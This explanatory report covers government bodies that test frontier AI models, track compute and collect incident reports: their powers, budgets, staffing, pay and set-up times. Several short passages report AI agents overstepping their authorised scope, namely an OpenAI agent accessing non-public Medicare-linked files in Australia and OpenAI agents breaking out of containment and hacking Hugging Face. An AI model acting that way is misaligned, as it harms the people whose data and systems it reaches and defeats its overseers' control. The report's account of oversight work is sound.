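# How well governments run AI evaluation, compute monitoring and incident reporting

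## The public bodies, their three jobs and how to judge their performance

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence through a small set of public bodies, most of them created since 2023. These bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities, track the chips and computing power used to build them, and collect reports when an AI system does harm or escapes its developer's control. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

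The companies that build frontier models know much more about them than any official does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's response, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. These laws depend on the checking, and a state can pass a sound law without employing anyone who can tell whether a company's safety report is any good.

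### Three jobs

Testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work. It is a directorate of the science department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. One of its research questions is how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks. A tester might have a model attack a practice network, record how many steps of the break-in it completes, and then check whether the safeguards on the public version would stop an ordinary user from getting the same help. The institute tests models both before and after release. Testing before release requires pre-deployment access, which is the developer's permission for an outside body to try the model before the public does.

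The American counterpart is on its third name. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its mandate towards national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that President Trump had by then renamed AI "super intelligence". Budget papers from earlier in 2026 use the name CAISI. The centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, although CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan for three of its senior officials to report to the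 White House.

Tracking chips and compute is closer to customs work than to computer science. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, enforces American export controls, including those on AI chips. If an exporter gets a licence to ship a few thousand chips to a data centre abroad, an official may visit some months later to check whether the chips are in the racks or have been resold.

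Some laws also use compute to set which companies they bind. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to write down their computing assumptions and classify themselves. The first count therefore comes from the company the law would bind, and a state that wants to check it needs someone who can redo the calculation.

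Public bodies also handle incident reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its authorised scope in a way that could have caused harm. Australia had one in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, accessed public and non-public files linked to an older data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The incident became known only in late September, iTnews reports, and ministers have since proposed a regulator for AI safety.

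California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally coordinates disaster response, already runs a portal for such reports under the state's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A California Assembly analysis of the bill put the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

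### Who can compel and who has to ask

UK AISI and CAISSI have no power to make a developer hand over a model, so they test by agreement. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) traces the American arrangement to voluntary promises by leading companies under President Biden, and the safety pact that President Trump obtained from them in September 2026 is voluntary too. Consent can produce a good deal of access, as the British institute's record of early testing suggests, but a developer can narrow or withdraw it, and may be most tempted to do so when a test matters most.

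The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, can request model evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Its enforcement powers over those providers date from 2 August 2026. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will gain its powers when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the top fine would be less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them, and a much smaller share for the largest.

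A public body that can compel one action cannot necessarily compel others. California can require a developer to report an incident, but that power does not extend to making it submit a model for testing. The state's Department of Justice, not Cal OES, handles enforcement. BIS can refuse an export licence and penalise a company that ships without one, but these powers do not let it control how a domestic developer tests a model. Australia's proposal is the broadest on paper, with compulsory independent evaluation, rapid disclosure of rogue behaviour and "significant penalties", but it still needs legislation.

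Powers and expertise are poorly matched across these bodies. UK AISI has the technical staff but can only ask companies to cooperate. New York can demand reports, but it made its first full-time hire for the new office only in September 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that staff of the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent, were already working on the law and that more full-time employees would follow. The state has put much of its testing capacity outside DIGIT, in a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate models and help the office review companies' safety frameworks.

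### Budgets and headcounts

Published figures for the same body often disagree, mostly because they count different things. The Associated Press gives CAISI's annual budget as $10 million and IFP gives it as $15 million, and both are right. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a federal fund for modernising technology lent the centre another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan makes $15 million. The smaller figure is the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan runs out.

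The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, of which about $16 million would be new money, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. That implies a base of roughly $11 million, which includes the appropriation but not the loan. Of the new money, $5 million would go to researching frontier models and publishing evaluations. The Associated Press found that the centre has meanwhile stopped publishing its research.

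The Associated Press also puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. UK AISI states its funding as £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. CAISSI's $10 million is about a ninth of that, and the $15 million figure is about a sixth. By any of these estimates, the United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing them.

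The British institute's budget is due to rise, but the annual increase is unclear because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million investment" as a single sum. That would nearly triple the institute's budget if spent in one year, but add less than half if spread over four. The same national Budget gives £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That money is for incident work and should not be counted as spending on testing.

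Headcounts also need care, because they may cover only part of an organisation. UK AISI's "100+" covers technical staff and leaves out its policy, operations and strategy teams. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people at the EU AI Office in August 2026. That is the total for two of the office's units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across those two units during 2027, amid complaints that the office is understaffed.

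Whole-agency figures can be very misleading, as Cal OES's budget shows. The Governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gives the agency $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Of that, $618,000 and two positions are for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Legislators passed the bill without an estimate of the agency's costs because late amendments had moved the work to Cal OES. The same budget proposes eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million a year afterwards. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports a request for $4.3 million, which matches if it combines the first two years.

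In New York, by contrast, two separate sums are easy to mistake for one. The state budget includes $10.4 million for the RAISE Act's computer systems and compliance team, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua. The $55 million in donations and capital that The Paypers mentions is for the centre at Binghamton.

The table compares the bodies, with a dash for each missing figure. BIS has no entry for money or staff because its totals cover all export controls, including those on machine tools and aircraft parts, and would mislead in the same way as the $3 billion for Cal OES.

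| Body | Parent department | Job | Legal powers | Latest budget | Latest headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models and researches safeguards | None to compel developers | AI Security Institute: £66 million a year. HM Treasury: a further £120 million promised in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | Tests models and develops standards | None to compel developers | Associated Press: $10 million a year. IFP: $15 million with the loan. House Science Committee: $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 | — (request includes 34 new AI posts at NIST) |
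| EU AI Office | European Commission, digital directorate-general | Supervises providers of general-purpose models | Can request evaluations, warn and fine | — | Politis: 71 in two units, about 40 more posts expected in 2027 |
| BIS | US Commerce Department | Enforces export controls, including those on AI chips | Can refuse licences and penalise violators | — | — |
| Cal OES | Governor of California | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Developers must report; the state Department of Justice enforces | California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee: $618,000 proposed for SB 53 in 2026–27 | Two positions proposed |
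| DIGIT, New York | Department of Financial Services | Registers large developers, reviews their frameworks, receives incident reports | From January 2027: compulsory registration and reporting, with fines | Finance.ua: $10.4 million for the RAISE Act | One full-time hire in September 2026, more to follow |
| Australian AI safety regulator (proposed) | — | Would enforce safety duties and incident disclosure | None until Parliament legislates | — | — |

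### Four measures of performance

The four measures of a body's performance are coverage (whether it reaches what it should), timeliness (whether it does so in time), accuracy (whether it gets the answer right) and effect (whether something changes as a result).

A hypothetical example shows how coverage, timeliness, accuracy and effect differ. Developers release ten frontier models in a year, and a testing body examines eight of them, six before release. Its coverage is 80 per cent and its timeliness is six out of eight. Later events show that it missed a dangerous ability in one of the eight, so its accuracy is seven out of eight. After reading its reports, developers strengthen the safeguards on two models. The body's effect is those two changes, less any the developers would have made anyway.

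Coverage is the share of relevant models, chips or incidents that a body reaches. The total is easier to count for frontier models, which are few and mostly released publicly, than for smuggled chips or unreported incidents. A law can also narrow which incidents count. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). By the statute's definition, Cal OES missed nothing, even though it had no right to a report on an incident that plainly mattered. Measuring coverage against all AI incidents is a better way to judge whether a government sees what it needs to see, though a low score may then be the fault of the legislature rather than the office.

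A public body's work is timely if it arrives before the decision it should inform. A model test should usually be finished before the model is released, and a chip shipment should be checked before the licence is granted. An incident report should arrive while other possible victims can still protect themselves. In 2026, according to IFP, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after its release. Any analysis by the agency would have come too late for its first round of warnings.

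An accurate finding matches the facts, but a test can appear to work and still produce an inaccurate one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. If the tester checks only that the booking went through, the agent passes even if it made a serious mistake on the way. A model can also fail because the question was faulty, IFP notes, or because the testers did not find the set-up that brings out its full ability. In the second case, the report will be falsely reassuring. Outsiders can catch such errors only if they can read the results, which they cannot do when CAISSI does not publish them.

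Effect is the hardest of the four to establish. UK AISI says that its access lets it support companies' safety decisions, but it is also the body with the most interest in making that claim. Good evidence would be a named safeguard that a developer changed after a test, with some reason to think that it would not have done so otherwise. For chip controls, the equivalent is a diverted shipment that officials stopped. In New York, evidence of effect could appear in the annual report that DIGIT must publish, which has to summarise the incident reports it has received and recommend changes to the act.

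The four measures leave out budgets and headcounts because these are inputs, and high spending does not show that a project is going well. Cal OES's digital 9-1-1 system is an example. The agency began seeking money for it in the 2018–19 budget and expected to finish by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019, most of it on running costs, and the completion date is now 2030. Every dispatch centre gets text and location data from the system, but only 23 of roughly 450 have begun to take voice calls over the new network, and none has moved over fully. Cal OES paused the transition in late 2024 after problems that included lost and misrouted calls.

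A public body's money and staff limit what it can do. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so CAISSI's $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for compute. It estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned tasks and $84 million for all of them. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, which may bias its figures, but a body can't run tests it can't afford. The estimate doesn't show whether a centre with $84 million would get its results out before a release, or get them right. The budget for Cal OES, the smallest entry in the table, also doesn't show whether its two people are enough for the work. They may be if the portal receives three reports a year, but they would be far too few if it receives three thousand.

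## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A government can fund a body and still fail to staff it. Britain set up the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) in November 2023 to build AI tools for the civil service, and three months later the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised it 70 staff. i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025 and had 46 employees in June 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The science department, also the parent department of UK AISI, blamed the underspend mainly on "delays in recruitment".

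Salaries for unfilled posts explain only part of the £7 million underspend. The unit spent £3.7 million on 46 staff, or about £80,000 each, so another 24 would have cost £1.9 million. If the average headcount over the year was nearer 40, the estimate rises to £2.8 million, which is still only two-fifths of the underspend. The rest may be money that the missing staff would have spent on computing and projects.

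Even so, hiring was slow. Trendall's *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (2024) reported just over 40 staff in September 2024, so the unit grew by about five in the next nine months. It had paused recruitment for the 2024 general election. In October, three months after the vote, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that recruitment would "resume shortly" (Parallel Parliament, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). By mid-2026 the unit's *About us* page listed about 60 staff.

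A shortage of applicants can't be the whole explanation, since nearly 250 people applied for one recent set of posts. The department denies that it has a hiring problem and says that finding the best people takes time. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the time is spent finding people and how much is spent hiring them once they are found.

### From advertisement to first test

Hiring can be delayed before a post is advertised, because a manager first needs permission to recruit, a grade for the post and approval of the pay. UK AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring but keep the usual interviews and oversight. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes them in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

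Direct-hire authority lets US agencies skip most of the normal hiring procedure when candidates are scarce. The federal personnel office allows it for technical AI roles through 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. CAISI, which is part of NIST, used it in February 2026 to advertise a post testing frontier models. The advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), was open for under three weeks, and NIST didn't have to rank the applicants or give preference to military veterans.

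Hiring shortcuts don't help when there are no vacancies. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". The UK AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, also listed no technical vacancies, although the institute had been recruiting a manager for its cyber team until the end of August.

The AI Security Institute's August job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, listed six stages: a written application, a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews. Researchers and engineers usually have one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and two to four interviews. The exercises resemble the job, but each extra stage gives good candidates more time to accept another offer.

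In the United States, NIST reads only the first two pages of an applicant's résumé, which must show, among other things, experience of customer service. Applicants can't qualify for the post through education, so someone with a new doctorate has to present the research behind it as work experience. An AI researcher whose record is a long list of papers could be rejected at this stage for reasons that have little to do with ability.

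Wallich has a similar complaint about Britain, where recruiters may hide applicants' names and use standard panels to reduce bias. He thinks these practices can make it harder to spot people with niche technical skills. In a field this small, a specialist's name may be the quickest guide to their past work.

The European route has the longest built-in wait. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office, send the AI Office an expression of interest, and wait for a vacancy. Officials then search for the "best matches" and may invite them to a multiple-choice test and an interview. The call closed on 8 September 2026 for about 40 posts that should open during 2027, so someone who applied on the last day could wait four to sixteen months for a post to open. The Commission can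 also postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short.

Nationality rules exclude some candidates regardless of their skills. CAISI hires only US citizens. The EU call requires citizenship of a member state and a working knowledge of a second EU language. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the stricter civil service rules.

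Security vetting offsets some of that British advantage. The August cyber post required SC clearance, a middle level of vetting that normally requires five years' residence in the UK. The institute's careers page gives a looser guide of two years or more for SC, and at least ten for the highest level. A Canadian researcher who moves to London from San Francisco could start work at UK AISI and still be unable to discuss classified findings for years. Wallich says experts in this position can't share what they know in classified settings.

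For one of CAISI's cyber posts, NIST asked for a current top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. This avoids the wait for vetting but limits the centre's choice to people who already have clearance, most of whom will have worked for the government or its contractors. UK AISI sponsors candidates through vetting, so it can choose from more people but has to wait longer for them to be cleared.

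New staff then need models to test and the computing power to test them. UK AISI advertises early access to several frontier models and "ample compute". IFP's costing for an expanded CAISSI budgets compute at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $30,000 a year for each technical employee. That may feel tight to someone used to a developer's data centres. The technology specialists the EU AI Office recruited in 2024 had to wait until August 2026 for the legal power to demand an evaluation.

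### The EU AI Office's search for a scientist

Two of the AI Office's most technical posts, the lead scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit, were empty when it opened in 2024. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported the vacancies and suggested that announcements might come that summer. The office filled the safety post in December 2025 and the adviser post in the summer of 2026, about 26 months after it opened.

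The European Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the credentials. They also warned that a weak appointment would harm later hiring, because the adviser would influence it and good scientists would be reluctant to join without a well-qualified leader.

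The Commission then advertised the post in November and December 2024. It received "dozens of applications" but had still not hired anyone by the following spring, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. It preferred a European, though its rules let it hire other nationals in some circumstances. It had good reason to be careful about doing so. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron.

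The European Commission's AI office had no lead scientific adviser when the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, along with a code of practice for developers. The vacancy mattered because the adviser's main task was to guide the testing of those models. The post was still empty that December, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse, the new safety head, had spent two decades in digital policy.

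The Commission eventually chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving that automated systems behave as intended, as Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). Politis reported his appointment just before the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted a European, and Abate is Italian, but it had to recruit him from a British university.

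Hiring for more junior roles went better. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two recruitment rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, and the safety unit attracted people from Google, Oxford and UK AISI. But at least two members of the office moved to UK AISI in 2025. Two departures are too few to show a steady loss of staff, though they would still hurt a small unit that needs several months to replace each person.

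Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while waiting to be hired. An informal wish to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slows hiring further. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people. They would have about 111 even if the Commission filled every planned post and nobody left.

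### Pay and contract terms

UK AISI pays technical staff more than the civil service normally allows by adding a "technical allowance" to their base salary, with both paid monthly. Its August notice placed the post outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. At the lowest of the five levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance brings the total to between £65,000 and £75,000. At the highest, a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 total £145,000, about four times the civil service median of £35,680.

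The allowance doesn't count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. The contribution would be £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole salary, including the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the final promotion raises pay by at least £10,000 without increasing the pension contribution.

CAISI's advertised salary range for 2026 was $121,785 to $197,200, up 1 per cent from the $120,579 to $195,200 in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* two months earlier. Neither notice offered pay above the ordinary federal limit, and the 2025 maximum equals the top of the ordinary scale in Washington. Direct-hire authority speeds up recruitment but doesn't raise that limit. IFP argues that, for senior researchers and team leaders, the centre needs two routes that would: special grades for senior scientific and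 technical staff, and the "excepted service", which is exempt from the usual competitive hiring rules.

The technical posts in the EU call are at Function Group IV, the highest grade for contract staff. The call's summary of terms gives no salary, but Transformer found a range of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings in 2025. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, so they take home more than British or American staff on the same pay.

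The table converts sterling at the October 2026 rate used earlier. The developers' figures come from Levels, a salary-tracking site, as reported by Fudzilla. They are from September 2025 and may be outdated.

| Employer and post | Annual pay | In dollars | Contract | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical levels 3 to 7 | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$195,000 | — | Almost any |
| CAISSI, technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | $121,785–$197,200 | Extendable up to four years | US citizens |
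| EU AI Office, contract staff | Transformer: $55,000–$120,000 in 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 | One year, extendable to six in total | EU citizens |
| i.AI, average for 2024–25 | £67,300 | $90,000 | — | — |
| OpenAI, software engineers | $238,000–$1.34 million | $238,000–$1.34 million | — | — |
| Meta | $212,000–$3.7 million | $212,000–$3.7 million | — | — |

The highest salary on UK AISI's scale is about four-fifths of an OpenAI software engineer's starting pay and about one-seventh of the top pay for that job. No plausible reform of civil service pay would close the gap with the top pay. The British and American salary caps are within 2 per cent of each other, so a lower cap can't explain why CAISI is so much smaller than UK AISI. A similar salary may still attract fewer people in San Francisco, where CAISI has an office near the AI developers.

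Contract terms add to the difference. An EU recruit initially gets a one-year contract. An American recruit may face a year-long trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The America First Policy Institute argues that strong job protections make agencies reluctant to hire, because they can't easily dismiss a bad hire. Weaker protections may well make managers more willing to hire, but they also give researchers with secure jobs elsewhere a reason to stay there.

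### Turnover and empty posts

Suppose that a testing body wants 100 technical people at work and each stays for two years on average. Half of them leave every year, so it must keep replacing them:

hires needed per year = headcount ÷ average tenure = 100 ÷ 2 = 50

If each replacement takes six months, half a year's hiring is always unfinished:

empty posts = hires per year × years to fill a post = 50 × 0.5 = 25

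If people stay for only 18 months, the body needs about 67 hires a year and has about 33 empty posts.

This calculation counts empty posts in addition to the 100 people, so the body would need 125 posts in the first case. If it had only 100 posts in total, each would be filled for two years and then empty for six months, so a fifth of the posts would be empty on average. The body would have 80 people at work and make 40 hires a year. With 18-month tenure, it would have 75 people at work and make 50 hires a year.

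A manager can reduce vacancies by hiring faster or by keeping people longer. In the earlier example of a body with 100 people at work, cutting the time to hire from six months to three would halve the empty posts to 12 or 13. Doubling tenure to four years would do the same and would also halve the number of hires, from 50 a year to 25. Having fewer hires matters because new staff take time to learn the job. If each needs three months, 50 hires a year means that 12 or 13 of the 100 are still learning at any moment.

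Fixed-term contracts set a minimum rate of turnover. Even if every EU contract agent stayed for the full six years, an office of 100 would have to replace about 17 a year, unless some moved to other kinds of post. With a four-year limit, it would have to replace 25. Promotion matters too, and Wallich says that rigid promotion structures in the British civil service frustrate staff.

The two-year tenure is an assumption, and actual figures for these bodies are hard to find. UK AISI's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The Associated Press says that CAISI "has experienced departures" but gives no number. In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The move could take more experience out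 of the centre's daily work.

The federal staff cuts of 2025 did less direct damage than people expected. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and described the AI institute as "gutted". Probationary employees are typically in their first year or two, or recently promoted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. The institute was founded in 2023, so it would have had many of them. In March, NIST dismissed 73 people, 42 of them from the offices that run semiconductor subsidies. Axios (2025) found no technical staff among the 73.

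The indirect damage is harder to measure. Some federal agencies asked dismissed employees to come back, but Axios doubted that people with science and technology skills would want to return, given the demand for them in private industry. Other staff may have resigned early, and potential applicants may have decided not to apply. A researcher choosing between CAISI and a university in 2026 would know that the institute had come close to losing much of its staff.

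### Whether pay is the main obstacle

The size of the pay gap makes pay the obvious explanation for staffing problems. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States for higher pay. UK AISI, which pays better than the AI Office, has also hired two of its staff.

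UK AISI is also the main evidence that governments can compete for technical staff. It has recruited more than 100, including senior people from AI developers, at a fraction of what developers pay. Its job advertisements offer early access to models, freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product, and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that it works like one of the "great startups within government". Wallich credits its mission with attracting strong technical people.

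This evidence is biased because it comes from the institute, its chair and a former employee. It also covers only people who took the job. Almost by definition, money didn't decide the matter for those who accepted £145,000 instead of several times as much. Pay might have mattered more to researchers who turned the institute down or never considered applying.

High pay doesn't guarantee that staff will stay either. Half of the founding team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left within three years of its launch, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who also left, complained that all the AI labs were building the same thing and described regular 12-hour days, including on weekends and holidays. Founders aren't typical employees, and some left for other reasons, such as illness. Still, a public body could attract people who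 are bored or exhausted at AI labs by offering different work and shorter hours.

Comparisons between public bodies don't establish how much pay affects hiring, because the bodies usually differ in other ways too. UK AISI and i.AI belong to the same department, and UK AISI, which has the higher pay scale, has hired far more people. This is consistent with pay making the difference, but UK AISI can also offer staff access to unreleased models, while i.AI builds tools that help officials with tasks such as summarising consultation responses. The comparison with the EU has the same problem, because UK AISI had not only higher salaries but also more money, rules that admitted more nationalities and a faster hiring process.

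Low pay doesn't keep everyone away: i.AI attracted nearly 250 applicants, and the Commission attracted dozens for its adviser post, though many of them may have been unsuitable. A record of how many offers each body made, how many people turned them down, and where those people went instead would be much better evidence than application numbers, and it would be easy to keep.

Pay probably decides who considers working for a public body, and the hiring process decides how many of them it hires. Government can't match a seven-figure offer whether the federal cap is $197,200 or $250,000. A higher cap would matter more for an experienced engineer who could earn $300,000 in industry and would accept a smaller pay cut for interesting work. Bodies that can't raise pay can still drop a pointless résumé limit or open their posts to more nationalities. The America First Policy Institute lists slow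 procedure and the low prestige of government technical jobs as barriers alongside pay. UK AISI seems to have solved the prestige problem better than any other body.

### Secondments and conflicts of interest

Borrowing staff avoids much of the hiring delay. American agencies can borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from other federal agencies that keep paying their salaries. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. IFP treats temporary assignments as a stopgap that couldn't staff even its minimal version of the centre. The turnover they create supports that view, since ten posts filled by one-year secondments need ten replacements every year.

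The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, or did until recently. An evaluator who has just left a developer may know where its safeguards are weak, but may also own its shares, have friends on the team whose model is being tested, or hope to return at several times the salary. The higher salary is equally an incentive for evaluators who have never worked in industry but would like to.

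The American rules rely on disclosure. New CAISI employees must report their finances, including shareholdings, confidentially to ethics officials within 30 days of starting and again every year. Contract staff at the EU AI Office are also subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The European Commission publishes the declarations of interests of the experts on its outside scientific panel, so journalists and rival companies can check them. Financial declarations are least useful for conflicts of interest that come from hoping for a future job, because the forms don't record such hopes.

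The White House took a much harder line in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Collin Burns had to give up the director's post at CAISI after officials realised that he had worked for Anthropic. A general ban on hiring people who have worked for AI companies would be simple to enforce, but governments would lose a lot of talent. In Europe and Britain, it would have excluded the AI Office's recruit from Google and UK AISI's first chief scientist.

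A narrower rule would bar former employees from testing their old company's models for a year or two. A large team could manage that easily, but a cyber team of five with two people from the same developer would have only three left to test that developer's next release. Governments could also ban staff from joining a developer soon after they leave, but that would put off candidates who see public service as a short break from industry.

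The America First Policy Institute's proposed "Tech Force Reserve" would worsen conflicts of interest, because it would let the government use technical staff without interrupting their private careers. This arrangement could work well for modernising a benefits website, but in frontier model testing it could give a competitor's engineer access to a developer's unreleased system.

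## How long it takes to set up a new body

A new AI testing body needs staff, a legal basis, money, a leader, premises with secure computers, and access to the models it will examine. Its set-up time is the time between the political decision to create it and its first usable output, such as a test result, a published finding or a formal demand to a company.

### Which steps can overlap

A new body needs money early because it can't hire without it. Hiring a leader should come next, since senior scientists are reluctant to join a team without one. Recruiting staff, setting up secure computing and talking with developers about access can then happen at the same time, but all three must be finished before the first test. A unit inside an existing ministry can often start without new legislation, but a body that will give companies orders needs legislation first.

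Suppose a government takes one month to release the money, two to find a leader and six to recruit a team, and the team's first test takes three, for a total set-up time of 12 months. Access talks start when the leader arrives and last four months, so they end in month seven, two months before the team is ready. If the government halves recruitment to three months, the team is ready in month six but has to wait a month for access. The first test then ends in month ten, so the body saves only two of the three months.

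If developers won't open their models for testing until a law takes effect in month 24, the first test ends in month 27, however fast the body recruits.

### Britain's taskforce

Britain started without a new law. Ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, in March 2023 and gave it £100 million on 24 April, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The money was for AI infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services were due within six months. Testing was not the taskforce's main purpose at that point, and it did not yet have a chair.

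In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government named the chair on 18 June and made safety research a key focus, ahead of an international summit that autumn. The taskforce now had a leader and something close to its later mission, so set-up time could be counted from June, which makes it eight weeks shorter than counting from the funding.

When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years' combined experience, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth used this total to measure progress, and it rose to 150 by the end of October and 168 by January. Senior people add the most to it, including some who didn't stay long. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped to plan the research,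 went back to his other work after six months.

Headcount is a simpler measure. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that the unit, by then called the AI Safety Institute, had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had just over 30 in May. Transformer puts the technical staff at about 90 in August 2025, out of about 250 staff in all, and there are now more than 100 technical staff. So the institute took 11 months from Hogarth's arrival to reach 30 and another 15 to reach 90.

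The taskforce worked inside the science department and got its first computing infrastructure with help from the prime minister's data science team, while a much larger supercomputer was under construction in Bristol. Outside organisations supplied expertise it had not yet hired staff to provide.

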